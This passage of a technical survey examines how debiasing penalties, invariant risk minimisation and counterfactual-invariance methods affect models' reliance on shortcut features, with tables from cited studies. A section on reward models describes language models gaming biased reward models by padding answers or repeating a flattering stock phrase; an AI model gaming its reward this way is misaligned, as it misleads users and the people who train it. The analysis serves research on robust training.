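- **Product of experts** adds the biased model's log probabilities to those of the main model, rescales the result into probabilities and trains it on the labels. If p is 0.9 and the main model is undecided between two labels, the combination already gives the right label 90%, so the main model has little to learn from that example. Developers use the main model alone after training.
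- **Confidence regularisation** first trains an ordinary model as a teacher. It raises the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − p, rescales them to add up to 1, and trains a new model to match them. If the teacher is 95% sure of the right label, the new model's target is 57% when p is 0.9 and 93% when p is 0.1.

### Better predictions with a more readable shortcut

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested whether debiasing methods also remove the shortcut from the model's representation. They trained BERT on two datasets of sentence pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI, and on FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against evidence. One shortcut was a negation word in the second sentence or the claim. For the sentence pairs, they also studied word overlap (every word of the second sentence appears in the first) and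 subsequences (the second sentence appears within the first).

Their linear probe measures both how accurately and how easily it can extract the shortcut. It trains on part of the data, uses its predictions to encode the shortcut labels of the next part, then adds that part to its training data and repeats. The better its predictions, the fewer bits the labels take. The compression score is the number of bits needed without the representation divided by the number needed with it. For 10,000 labels split evenly between two values, a score of 1 means the labels take 10,000 bits with the representation, and a score of 4 means they take 2,500.

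The table shows compression scores on MultiNLI, averaged over five training runs. It also shows accuracy on misleading pairs from the HANS test set, in which the overlap is present but the first sentence does not entail the second. Debiased focal loss is a version of reweighting that multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where γ sets the strength of the reweighting.

| Training | Overlap: compression | Overlap: accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: accuracy |
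|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Accuracy improved in every case, and the shortcut became easier to extract. Raising γ from 1 to 4 made both kinds of overlap even easier to extract. The change seems specific to the shortcut, because probes for nine other properties of the text, such as tense, scored similarly on ordinary and debiased models. Mendelson and Belinkov also checked that the trend did not depend on pooling sentence pairs with different labels, which could have let the probe guess the shortcut from the label.

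The relationship is less consistent across all the datasets. The correlation between models' gains on misleading data and their compression scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.76 in six cases and was −0.26 in the seventh, negation words on MultiNLI. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant at the 5% level. On SNLI, confidence regularisation made overlap harder to extract (a compression score of 4.2, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training) but still raised accuracy on misleading pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%.

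The methods may explain why the shortcut becomes more readable. With confidence regularisation, the new model's target depends on how well the shortcut predicts the label, so the model has to detect the shortcut to match that target. Reweighting can overcorrect. Suppose there are two labels, the shortcut points to the correct one in 90% of examples, and the biased model always gives the label it points to a probability of 90%. With γ = 1, the examples where the shortcut is right have the same total weight as those where it is wrong. With γ = 2, the shortcut is right in only 10% of the weighted data, so a model can lower its loss by using the shortcut in reverse.

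Using the shortcut in reverse would also raise accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs, so these results do not show that the last layer ignores the shortcut. Accuracy on the whole of HANS is a better guide because the full set also contains pairs where overlap gives the right answer. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* that this accuracy rose from 61.2% with ordinary training to between 64.9% and 67.3% with the three methods. This improvement is much smaller than the gains on the misleading pairs alone.

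Lyu and colleagues also found that all three methods made the shortcuts easier to extract, and that confidence regularisation had the highest compression score in every test. Their own method adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of examples that have the same label but different shortcut features, and pushes apart those that have different labels but similar shortcut features. On MultiNLI, it lowered the compression score for overlap from 3.3 to 2.8 and raised accuracy on HANS to 68.3%. Product of experts reached nearly the same accuracy (67.3%) with a score of 3.7, so two models can behave similarly even when the shortcut is easier to extract from one of them. The contrastive method had a clearer advantage on ordinary MultiNLI data, where it matched ordinary training at 84.2%, while product of experts scored 81.6%.

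### The model may switch to another shortcut

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested what debiased models use in place of the targeted shortcut. They built six datasets, each with a core feature that determines the label and two shortcuts that are independent of that feature and of each other. The debiasing method targets one shortcut, a telltale word or number. The other, a match between the two texts or number sequences, represents a shortcut the developer has not noticed.

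With reweighting and product of experts, BERT's answers agreed with the targeted shortcut about half the time, the rate expected if the shortcut has no influence. The table shows how often the answers agreed with the hidden shortcut, where 50% again means no influence. The last two columns give accuracy on data with neither shortcut.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, product of experts |
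|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Test a sum for divisibility | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.5% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Follow "and" and "or" | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% | 100% | 93.8% |
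| Resolve a pronoun | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

Debiasing increased the influence of the hidden shortcut in 15 of 18 cases, and the three exceptions all involved confidence regularisation. Models switched almost completely to the hidden shortcut on the divisibility and pronoun tasks, which BERT could not learn from the core feature. A developer who tested only the targeted shortcut would have concluded that debiasing had worked on these models.

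With the hidden shortcut removed, the targeted shortcut was the only one in the data. Debiasing again removed most of its influence, but accuracy clearly improved only for comparing two numbers, from 86.7% to about 95% with reweighting or product of experts. Accuracy on the pronoun and divisibility tasks stayed near 50%. The models for those two tasks had mostly stopped using the shortcut but had nothing better to use. Ravichander and colleagues report the same conclusions for DeBERTa-large, a larger and newer model than BERT.

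### Penalising alignment instead of readability

If a shortcut in a model's representation does no harm when the last layer doesn't use it, a penalty could leave the shortcut there and only separate it from the core feature. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried such a penalty on two language models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The paper appeared in the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

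Singh fits one linear probe for the label and another for the shortcut, and measures their alignment as the absolute cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. This value is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel. During training, a penalty with λ = 0.1 discourages the last layer's representation from varying along both directions together. Singh refits the probes on balanced data every ten steps.

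Two experiments used film reviews labelled as positive or negative. In one, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third experiment used MultiNLI, with word overlap as the shortcut. The shortcut was present in 99% of training reviews, and word overlap agreed with the label in 99% of training sentence pairs. The table gives accuracy on reviews without the shortcut and, for MultiNLI, on balanced sentence pairs.

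| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With penalty | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | +10.0 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | +10.0 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | +10.0 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | +10.0 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | −0.2 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | −0.2 |

For capitals, the penalty lowered the alignment from 0.28 to 0.07 on Llama and from 0.23 to 0.05 on Gemma. For the speaker prefix, the alignment was already below 0.01, although a probe could detect the prefix almost perfectly. Singh concludes that the prefix was available to the models but mostly separate from what they used to judge sentiment, so the penalty had little to correct.

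These results need replication before anyone relies on them. All the penalty experiments used a single random seed, and the extra seeds in the appendix cover only experiments without the penalty, in plots labelled "illustrative". The four successful cases also all show gains of exactly 10.0 points, across two models and two very different shortcuts. With 2,000 test examples, sampling error alone would normally make such gains differ by around a point. The baseline is unstable too, since Llama without the penalty scored 69.6% in this experiment but 49.0% in a separate one with the same 99% capitals shortcut.

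The speaker prefix also had more influence than its low alignment suggests. Llama scored 100% on reviews with the prefix and 86.0% on reviews without it. In a separate experiment, a Llama model trained on reviews without the capitals shortcut reached only 93.2% on clean text, so the perfect score very likely depended on the prefix. Singh did not test reviews with the wrong prefix, a test that would have measured reliance directly.

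A model can rely on a shortcut even when the probes for the shortcut and the intended feature have low alignment. In the two-number example, the probes for bird and background use b and g separately, so they are perpendicular and their alignment is zero. The ordinarily trained last layer still follows the background whenever the two disagree. A last layer can also ignore a feature that lies at an angle θ to another and still respond to the other as strongly as if they were perpendicular, but its weights must be 1/sin θ times as large. At an alignment of 0.28, that is only 4% larger, so the angle alone can't explain why Llama lost 30 points when the capitals disappeared.

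### When a shortcut left in the representation matters

A shortcut that the last layer doesn't use does not harm predictions while the model stays fixed, but further training can make the model rely on it again. In the two-number example, refitting the last layer on the original data immediately restores the weight of 2.94 on the background. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) tests this on gender-debiased language models. The researchers froze the models and retrained only their classification layers on biased data. Bias returned in every model, and the compression score predicted how much.

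Continued training can have a similar effect without a new dataset. In most of the Group DRO runs that Izmailov and colleagues examined, the last saved version of the network did poorly on its worst group, but retraining the last layer on balanced data significantly improved its accuracy on that group. The network still represented the core feature, but its last layer had stopped giving that feature enough weight.

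Erasing the shortcut would prevent a new last layer from using it, as long as the encoder stayed frozen. If fine-tuning also changed the encoder, the network could learn the shortcut again, because the background is still in the photographs. A developer therefore needs to measure reliance again after any fine-tuning, whether or not a probe could read the shortcut beforehand.

Erasure can also remove information the model needs. Mendelson and Belinkov note that making negation easier to extract is not necessarily bad. Treating every "not" as a sign of contradiction is a shortcut, but a model still has to detect "not" to tell "the shop is open" from "the shop is not open".

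## Do penalties for consistency across environments find the core feature?

Penalties on saliency maps and representations usually require someone to identify the shortcut first, whereas a penalty on differences between environments only requires the developer to keep data from different sources separate. Suppose 90% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 80% in photographs from another. The link between grass and cows varies, but a cow's shape indicates a cow equally well in both countries. A penalty that favours stable links should make the model rely on shape rather than grass, even if nobody has identified grass as a shortcut.

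### Two ways to penalise an unstable link

Arjovsky and colleagues call their version of this idea invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Enforcing this exactly would mean solving a separate fitting problem for every environment inside the main one. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore fixes the classifier as multiplication by w = 1 and checks whether a slightly different w would do better:

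loss = sum over environments of [R + λ × (slope of R with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

R is the risk, meaning the average loss in one environment.

In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label on 90% and 80% of images, and the digit matches it on 75% in both. With labels of +1 and −1 and a loss of half the squared error, a model that uses only colour does best with outputs of ±0.8 in the first environment and ±0.6 in the second. If it outputs ±0.7 in both, the slopes of the loss with respect to a multiplier on the output are −0.07 and +0.07, so it incurs a penalty. A model that uses only the digit does best with ±0.5 in both environments and incurs no penalty.

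The other common penalty, V-REx, compares the environments' risks directly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adds λ times their variance to their sum, and proves that the total grows without limit as λ rises unless all the risks are equal. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, object that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification and propose using the square root of the variance instead.

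Requiring equal risk across environments is different from requiring a stable link between a feature and the outcome. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example where X₁ causes Y, suppose the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The correct rule, which predicts Y from X₁ with a weight of 1, then has mean squared errors of 10 and 20. V-REx penalises this rule heavily because its risk differs between environments, while IRMv1 doesn't penalise it.

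### The original result on Colored MNIST

IRMv1 raised accuracy in the test environment from 17.1% to 66.9%, averaged over ten runs, while accuracy in the training environments fell from 87.4% to 70.8%. Both results are fairly close to the ideal of 75%.

We can roughly estimate reliance from these figures by assuming that a network follows colour on a share r of the images and the digit on the rest. Colour gives the right label on an average of 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, so the network's accuracy would fall by 75r points between training and test. By this estimate, the ordinary network followed colour on about 94% of images and the IRMv1 network on about 5%.

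Arjovsky and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models, where they could measure reliance directly from the weights. The data came from three training environments and included ten causes of the label and ten effects of it. In every variant, IRM gave the non-causal features smaller weights than ordinary training did, often by orders of magnitude.

The conditions of the digit experiment favored IRMv1, though. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRMv1 settings with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues also warned that a penalty based on a linear classifier can be zero for a predictor that is not invariant. They left open whether the task loss would always rule out such predictors.

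### A model with zero penalty and more reliance

Penalties for consistency across environments do not always find the core feature, as Kamath and colleagues showed with a simplified version of Colored MNIST. Each image is reduced to two numbers, one for the digit and one for the colour, and each number is either +1 or −1. The digit matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The digit is therefore the better predictor throughout, which should make the task easier than the original.

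Suppose the digit indicates +1. Write a for the model's output when colour agrees and b for its output when colour disagrees, with the signs reversed when the digit indicates −1. Reliance on colour is then a − b. With the same loss as before, the slope in each environment is zero when:

0.74a² + 0.26b² = 0.70a + 0.10b

0.70a² + 0.30b² = 0.65a + 0.15b

The coefficients on the left are the shares of images where digit and colour agree and where they disagree. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.04(a² − b²) = 0.05(a − b), so a = b or a + b = 1.25.

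If a = b, the model ignores colour, and the equations give either an output of 0.8 or the useless model that always outputs zero. The equations also have solutions where a + b = 1.25, such as a = 0.956 and b = 0.294. This model uses colour, yet its penalty is zero. It also fits the training data better than the digit-only model, so IRMv1 selects it over that model when λ is very large.

| Model | a | b | Reliance on colour | Total penalty | Average training loss | Loss when colour is right 10% of the time |
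|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.0000035 | 0.156 | 0.30 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.38 |
| Digit only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.18 |

The penalty falls to zero while reliance on colour rises by a third. (Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ordinary training in the last column, but their predictor gives 0.30.) Their plot of the solutions shows this reliance increasing steadily with λ.

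The penalty doesn't detect this because it tests only whether scaling all the outputs up or down together would help. The model is slightly too confident when digit and colour agree and too cautious when they disagree, and in each environment the two errors cancel. A classifier that could adjust the two outputs separately would reveal these errors. The full version of IRM, which requires such a classifier, selects the digit-only model here.

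More environments of the same kind would not make the faulty model's penalty positive. Both sides of each equation are linear in the colour's error rate, so if they are equal at two error rates, they are equal at all of them. The faulty model's penalty is therefore zero at every error rate, even in the inverted environment where it does worst. Adding environments can, however, change which zero-penalty model has the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues calculate that IRMv1 selects the digit-only model if the colour's error rate, averaged over the training environments, is between 29% and 71%.

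The damage is limited in two ways. All three models follow the digit whenever it conflicts with colour, so they are all right 90% of the time in every environment and differ only in their confidence. Repeating the algebra for other error rates also shows that the faulty solutions exist only if the digit indicates the wrong label on less than about 14.6% of images. In the original Colored MNIST, the benchmark that made IRMv1 known, the digit indicates the wrong label on 25% of images, so this failure does not occur there.

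V-REx also avoids this particular failure. In the two-number example, the risks are equal only if a = b or a + b = 2.5. Models with a + b = 2.5 have a loss of at least 0.28, so the digit-only model, which has a = b, has the lowest loss of the equal-risk models at 0.18.

Kamath and colleagues then trained real networks on coloured digits, trying 100 random settings for each method. On the original task, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training. On a second task, which used the error rates from the worked example, the two methods did about equally well. IRMv1 did better there than the algebra predicts, probably because training stopped short of the minimum. On both tasks, the IRMv1 network with the best training objective did no better in the test environment than a model that always outputs zero.

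Small samples create a further difficulty, because no link is perfectly stable in a finite dataset. Kamath and colleagues calculated which models have a penalty of exactly zero in three environments. When the digit's error rate was exactly 25% in each, this requirement gave the digit-only model. They then changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, as sampling might, and made similar changes to the colour. Only a model that always outputs zero still met the requirement in all three. A moderate penalty weight λ can allow for such noise, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

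### How many environments does the method need?

The two-number example has a single shortcut. With several, a model can mix them so that their variations cancel. Suppose photographs of cows and camels offer two shortcuts, background and lighting. Each has variance 1, and its average is positive for cows and equally negative for camels:

| | Background average for cows | Lighting average for cows | Average of the sum |
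|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second country | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Country with the first one's links reversed | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each shortcut varies between the two training countries, but their sum does not. A classifier based on the sum is optimal in both countries and right 98% of the time, so it satisfies even the full version of IRM. In the third country it is right 2% of the time. If a core feature such as shape were right only 84% of the time, training would likely favor the sum. Adding a training country where both shortcuts average 1 would reveal that the sum is not stable, because it would average 2 there.

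Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove a general version in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They assume that features follow bell curves around averages that depend on the label, and that the input is a linear mixture of those features. If there are more environments than shortcut dimensions, then apart from degenerate cases, any useful linear representation that satisfies IRM uses only core features. If there are no more environments than shortcut dimensions, and the shortcut averages are linearly independent, some solution uses the shortcuts and has a lower risk than the best invariant one. Photographs have many possible shortcut features, and developers rarely have data from that many distinct sources.

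Arjovsky and colleagues' own simulations succeeded with three environments and ten non-causal features, so the worst case doesn't always occur. Their environments differed in how noisy the variables were rather than in the variables' averages, which Rosenfeld and colleagues vary.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the core features within a certain distance of each training environment's centre. Everywhere else, it uses both core features and shortcuts, as a predictor from ordinary training would. In many dimensions, nearly all the data from an environment lie within that distance, so the predictor uses shortcuts on almost no training examples. With 100 shortcut dimensions and one choice of distance, the share of such examples is at most about four in a million by their formula. The penalty is proportional to the square of this share, so it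 is practically zero.

In a new environment far from the training ones, almost all the data fall in the region where the predictor uses the shortcuts. If the shortcuts' links to the label reverse strongly enough in that environment, the predictor is wrong more than about 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and similar penalties.

The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but training might not find it. Switching rules outside the training data lowers the loss only slightly, on those few exceptional examples, so training has only a weak incentive to produce a network that does this. The proof does establish that a penalty near zero is not evidence that a model relies little on shortcut features in an environment unlike those used for training.

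### Better features, better optimisation, more varied environments

Giving a network better features before applying a penalty doesn't necessarily make it rely on the core feature. A penalty can only select among features the network has learned, so it could fail because the core feature isn't among them. A developer might therefore train the network to recognise both digits and colours first. Kirichenko and colleagues found, by replacing networks' last layers, that ordinary training often does learn the core feature. But when Kamath and colleagues used a network that processed the grey image and its colour separately, which brought it closer to the two-number example, IRMv1's disadvantage compared with ordinary training became clearer. Cleaner features make it easier to reach the minimum of the objective, but that doesn't help if the minimum itself relies on the shortcut.

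Better optimisation has the same limitation. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), it helped on only one of two versions of Colored MNIST. The paper compares two ways of imposing the IRMv1 condition. A plain penalty method gave a cross-entropy of 0.69 in training and testing on both versions, which is the loss of a model that gives every image a 50% probability. An augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts how strongly it enforces each condition during training, left the test loss at 0.69 on the first version but lowered it to 0.47 on the second, closing about half of the gap to an ideal model. The ideal model scored 0.58 on the first version and 0.24 on the second, while ordinary training scored 1.44 and 0.73. Combining the augmented Lagrangian method with a different penalty, which the paper calls MRI-v1, lowered the test losses to 0.64 and 0.29.

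More varied environments are the most convincing remedy, since both sets of proofs support them, but they also help ordinary training. If colour matched the label only half the time across the pooled environments, a model trained without any penalty would gain nothing by using it. Rosenfeld and colleagues similarly argue that, for nonlinear models, ordinary training would do about as well as IRM if the environments covered the range of possible conditions. The penalties are most useful when the environments differ enough to reveal the shortcut but using it still improves accuracy on the pooled data.

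### Comparing outputs across shortcut values

If the developer knows the shortcut, they can use its values in place of environments. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor counterfactually invariant if changing the shortcut's value, with all else fixed, would never change its output. Such a predictor does not rely on the shortcut for any input.

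Checking directly that a model's output doesn't change with the shortcut requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the shortcut. Without such pairs, a developer can still check a statistical consequence of this invariance, such as whether outputs have the same distribution for water backgrounds as for land backgrounds. Veitch and colleagues penalise the difference between these distributions using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They compare one output across shortcut values, whereas the benchmark by Müller and Berens uses MMD to compare two parts of a representation. A network therefore cannot satisfy Veitch and colleagues' penalty by storing the shortcut twice.

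The comparison can cover all the data (the unconditional form) or only examples with the same label (the conditional form). Which one is right depends on how the data came about:

| Causal structure | Example | Form that a counterfactually invariant model satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the input | A reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text, and the film's genre is the shortcut | Conditional |
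| The input shapes the label, and a hidden cause links shortcut and label | The text of a product review earns "helpful" votes, and its positive tone is the shortcut | Unconditional |
| The input shapes the label, and the link comes only from which examples entered the dataset | Only some combinations of tone and votes make it into the data | Conditional |

The last row also requires that the shortcut have no real influence on the label. The Waterbirds dataset resembles the case in the first row. The unconditional form would penalize a perfect bird classifier on this dataset, because most birds pictured against water are waterbirds.

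The conditional form can be just as wrong. Suppose half of all product reviews are well written and, independently, half are about books. Reviews of books are all positive in tone, and the rest are all negative. Readers mark a review as helpful if it is well written or about a book. A model that judges only the writing has the same distribution of outputs for positive and negative reviews, so it satisfies the unconditional form. But among the helpful reviews, all the negative ones are well written, compared with half of the positive ones, so the conditional penalty would push the model away from judging the writing. Veitch and colleagues warn that the wrong form may fail to produce invariance or discard more information than necessary.

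A model can satisfy even the right form of the penalty while relying completely on the shortcut. Let r be an irrelevant property of the text that is +1 or −1 equally often, and let z be the shortcut, also +1 or −1. Suppose the model outputs r × z. For either value of z, the output is +1 half the time, so the penalty is zero, yet changing z reverses every output. The task loss does little to favor this rule, but the example shows why Veitch and colleagues describe the statistical condition as necessary but not sufficient.

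*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case where the label and the shortcut both affect the input. It uses the same unconditional comparison, but first reweights the data to make label and shortcut independent. Each example's weight is the share of the data that its combination of label and shortcut would have under independence, divided by its actual share. If two labels are equally common and the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples, a waterbird over water gets a weight of 0.25/0.475 = 0.53, and a waterbird over land gets 0.25/0.025 = 10.

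Makar and colleagues prove that the penalty produces inaccurate models without the reweighting. Reweighting alone would be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data a few heavily weighted exceptions make its results unstable. The penalty is meant to reduce that instability. It can also overfit, so that the model's outputs match across shortcut values on the training data but not on new data. They therefore measure the penalty again on held-out data and reject any model for which it differs significantly from zero.

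### Length and style in reward models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, and the usual formula sets the probability of that preference to 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model can then score higher by padding its answers.

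Earlier remedies focused on length and included subtracting a length penalty from the reward, balancing the training pairs, and giving the reward model separate outputs for quality and length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, instead apply the MMD penalty to reward models. They sort answers into bins by length, or by another shortcut, and penalise differences in the distribution of rewards between bins. The unconditional version compares all answers together, while the conditional version compares preferred and rejected answers separately.

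In their clearest test of the two forms, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. A reward model that judged only correctness would therefore give higher average rewards to answers with the phrase, which the unconditional penalty would punish but the conditional penalty would not. They then trained the language model Llama 3 8B against each reward model and drew 50 answers to every test question. The table shows the share of questions for which all 50 answers contained the phrase, averaged over three runs.

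| Reward model | All 50 answers contain the phrase |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.7% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% |

The order fits the theory, but the measure exaggerates the differences. If every answer contained the phrase independently with the same probability, 92.7% would correspond to a rate of 99.8% per answer, and 19.8% to a rate of 96.8%. The true rates probably vary between questions, so the improvement could be much larger than three points, but these figures aren't enough to tell. The user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so the test measures how often the model produces a stock phrase and is weak evidence of whether it flatters people who are wrong.

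A second experiment used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon, selected so that all the positive ones mentioned one concept, such as food. The preferred answer gave the correct sentiment and the rejected answer gave the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured how far mentioning a concept shifted the model towards "positive" or "negative". The figures for this shift are averages over the three concepts in each dataset, ignoring direction. The accuracy figures cover reviews that mention the concept.

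| Reward model | Yelp: shift | Yelp: accuracy | IMDB: shift | IMDB: accuracy | Amazon: shift | Amazon: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 13.9 | 70.1% | 18.2 | 73.9% | 9.9 | 67.0% |
| Unconditional | 3.8 | 97.7% | 11.7 | 88.0% | 2.3 | 65.3% |
| Conditional | 0.6 | 98.6% | 6.2 | 57.6% | 1.8 | 82.4% |

The conditional penalty reduced the shift most on every dataset, but on IMDB accuracy fell to 57.6%, not far above chance, and a model that guesses at random shows no shift. The unconditional penalty reduced the shift less on IMDB and raised accuracy by 14 points. The unconditional penalty is less clearly wrong in this experiment because every review appears once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. A perfect reward model would therefore have the same distribution of rewards whether or not a review mentioned food, so it would satisfy both penalties.

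Wang and colleagues compared their penalties with a reward model that had an explicit length penalty. Both versions of the MMD penalty produced language models with higher win rates. They also had reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt, and the highest-ranked answers got shorter as the MMD penalty got stronger. This correlation between length and reward across different answers doesn't measure reliance on length, because the shorter answers may have been better in other ways. A reward model that still relied on length, but had learned to prefer short answers regardless of quality, would also pass this test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to turn a 100-word answer into an equivalent 50-word one, which is why they penalise distributions.

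It is also unclear whether zero reliance on length is the right goal. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful. Padding and useful detail both make an answer longer, and a penalty based on length bins does not separate the two.

Only one of the four experiments came close to changing only the shortcut. It used question templates about decisions such as who should receive a kidney transplant, varying the patient's age, race and gender. Without a penalty on the reward model, the resulting language model had an average discrimination score of 0.121. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 0.058 and the conditional penalty to 0.084. But when the questions conveyed these attributes implicitly, the conditional penalty raised the score for gender from 0.181 to 0.264. These scores measure the language model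 after further training, so they are only indirect evidence of the reward model's reliance on the shortcut.

Some later work strengthens or supplements the evidence for the core feature instead of penalising the shortcut. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a training signal that estimates how well an answer matches the intention behind the prompt. With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 3.6% on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model prefers the better answer. This gain could come from judging content better while relying on length as much as before.

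Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the training data instead. Their method, Crome, adds pairs of answers that differ mainly in superficial attributes and labels them as ties, so the reward model incurs a loss whenever it scores them differently. It also adds pairs that differ in a specific aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy, to keep the model sensitive to quality. Training on the tied pairs comes much closer to penalising reliance itself than comparing length bins does, provided the two answers in each pair are equally good.

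Language models can now write such pairs, which removes part of the original reason for penalising distributions. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) builds on the causal model of Makar and colleagues but edits the text when the classifier is in use. For a biography in which gender is a shortcut for occupation, a language model changes the names and pronouns but keeps the description of the job. Editing the length of an answer in the same way would let researchers directly measure how much a reward model relies on length.

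## Is a penalty better than rebalancing the data, and what does it cost?

Rebalancing changes the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. It can use the same shortcut labels that a penalty does, so a penalty is worth using only if it makes better use of those labels or works where rebalancing can't. A penalty also requires the extra work of choosing its weight, λ.

### Validation data with the same shortcut favour a weak penalty

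Developers usually choose λ by accuracy on validation data, which they held back from training. Suppose a model follows the shortcut on a share r of its inputs and the core feature on the rest. If the shortcut is right on a share s of the validation data and the core feature on a share c, the validation accuracy is

r × s + (1 − r) × c = c + r × (s − c)

A penalty that works lowers r, which also lowers validation accuracy if s is greater than c. A developer who chooses the penalty by validation accuracy therefore picks one that is too weak. With c = 90% and s = 95%, a model that ignores the shortcut scores five points lower than one that always follows it. On balanced validation data, where s = 50%, the model that ignores the shortcut scores 40 points higher.

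The validation data don't have to be balanced, because the better model scores higher whenever s is below c. But the difference is hard to detect when s is close to c. With s = 88%, c = 90% and 200 validation images, a model that relies completely on the shortcut gets only four fewer answers right than one that doesn't use it at all.

### One penalty, two selection rules, 10% or 65%

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the choice of settings matters. They compared ordinary training with eight other methods on seven image datasets, each divided into environments. Five of the eight penalise differences between environments, including IRM, gradient reversal and an MMD penalty on the representation. For each method and test environment they drew 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900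 networks. They then applied three rules for choosing among the settings:

- Pick the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training environments.
- Leave out one training environment at a time, test on it, and pick the highest average.
- Pick the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test environment. The researchers call this rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid benchmark, because a developer would not have these images.

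The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST in the environment where colour usually points to the wrong label.

| Method | Training environments | Leave one out | Test environment (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| IRM | 10.1% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| MMD | 10.5% | 22.8% | 50.2% |
| Gradient reversal | 10.0% | 10.2% | 29.3% |

With the oracle, IRM came close to the 66.9% reported by Arjovsky and colleagues, who also used the test environment to choose their settings. With either of the other rules, it did no better than a model that always follows colour. Leaving out an environment doesn't help here because colour is usually right in both training environments, so the one left out contains the same shortcut. The oracle also improved ordinary training by 20 points, so a penalty tuned with it should be compared with a baseline tuned the same way.

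When the two training environments included the one with reversed colours, ordinary training scored 72.7% and 73.2% on the remaining environments under the first rule, about what networks achieve on grey digits. Colour matched the label about half the time in the pooled data, so it didn't help predict the label, and IRM did no better than ordinary training (72.0% and 73.2%).

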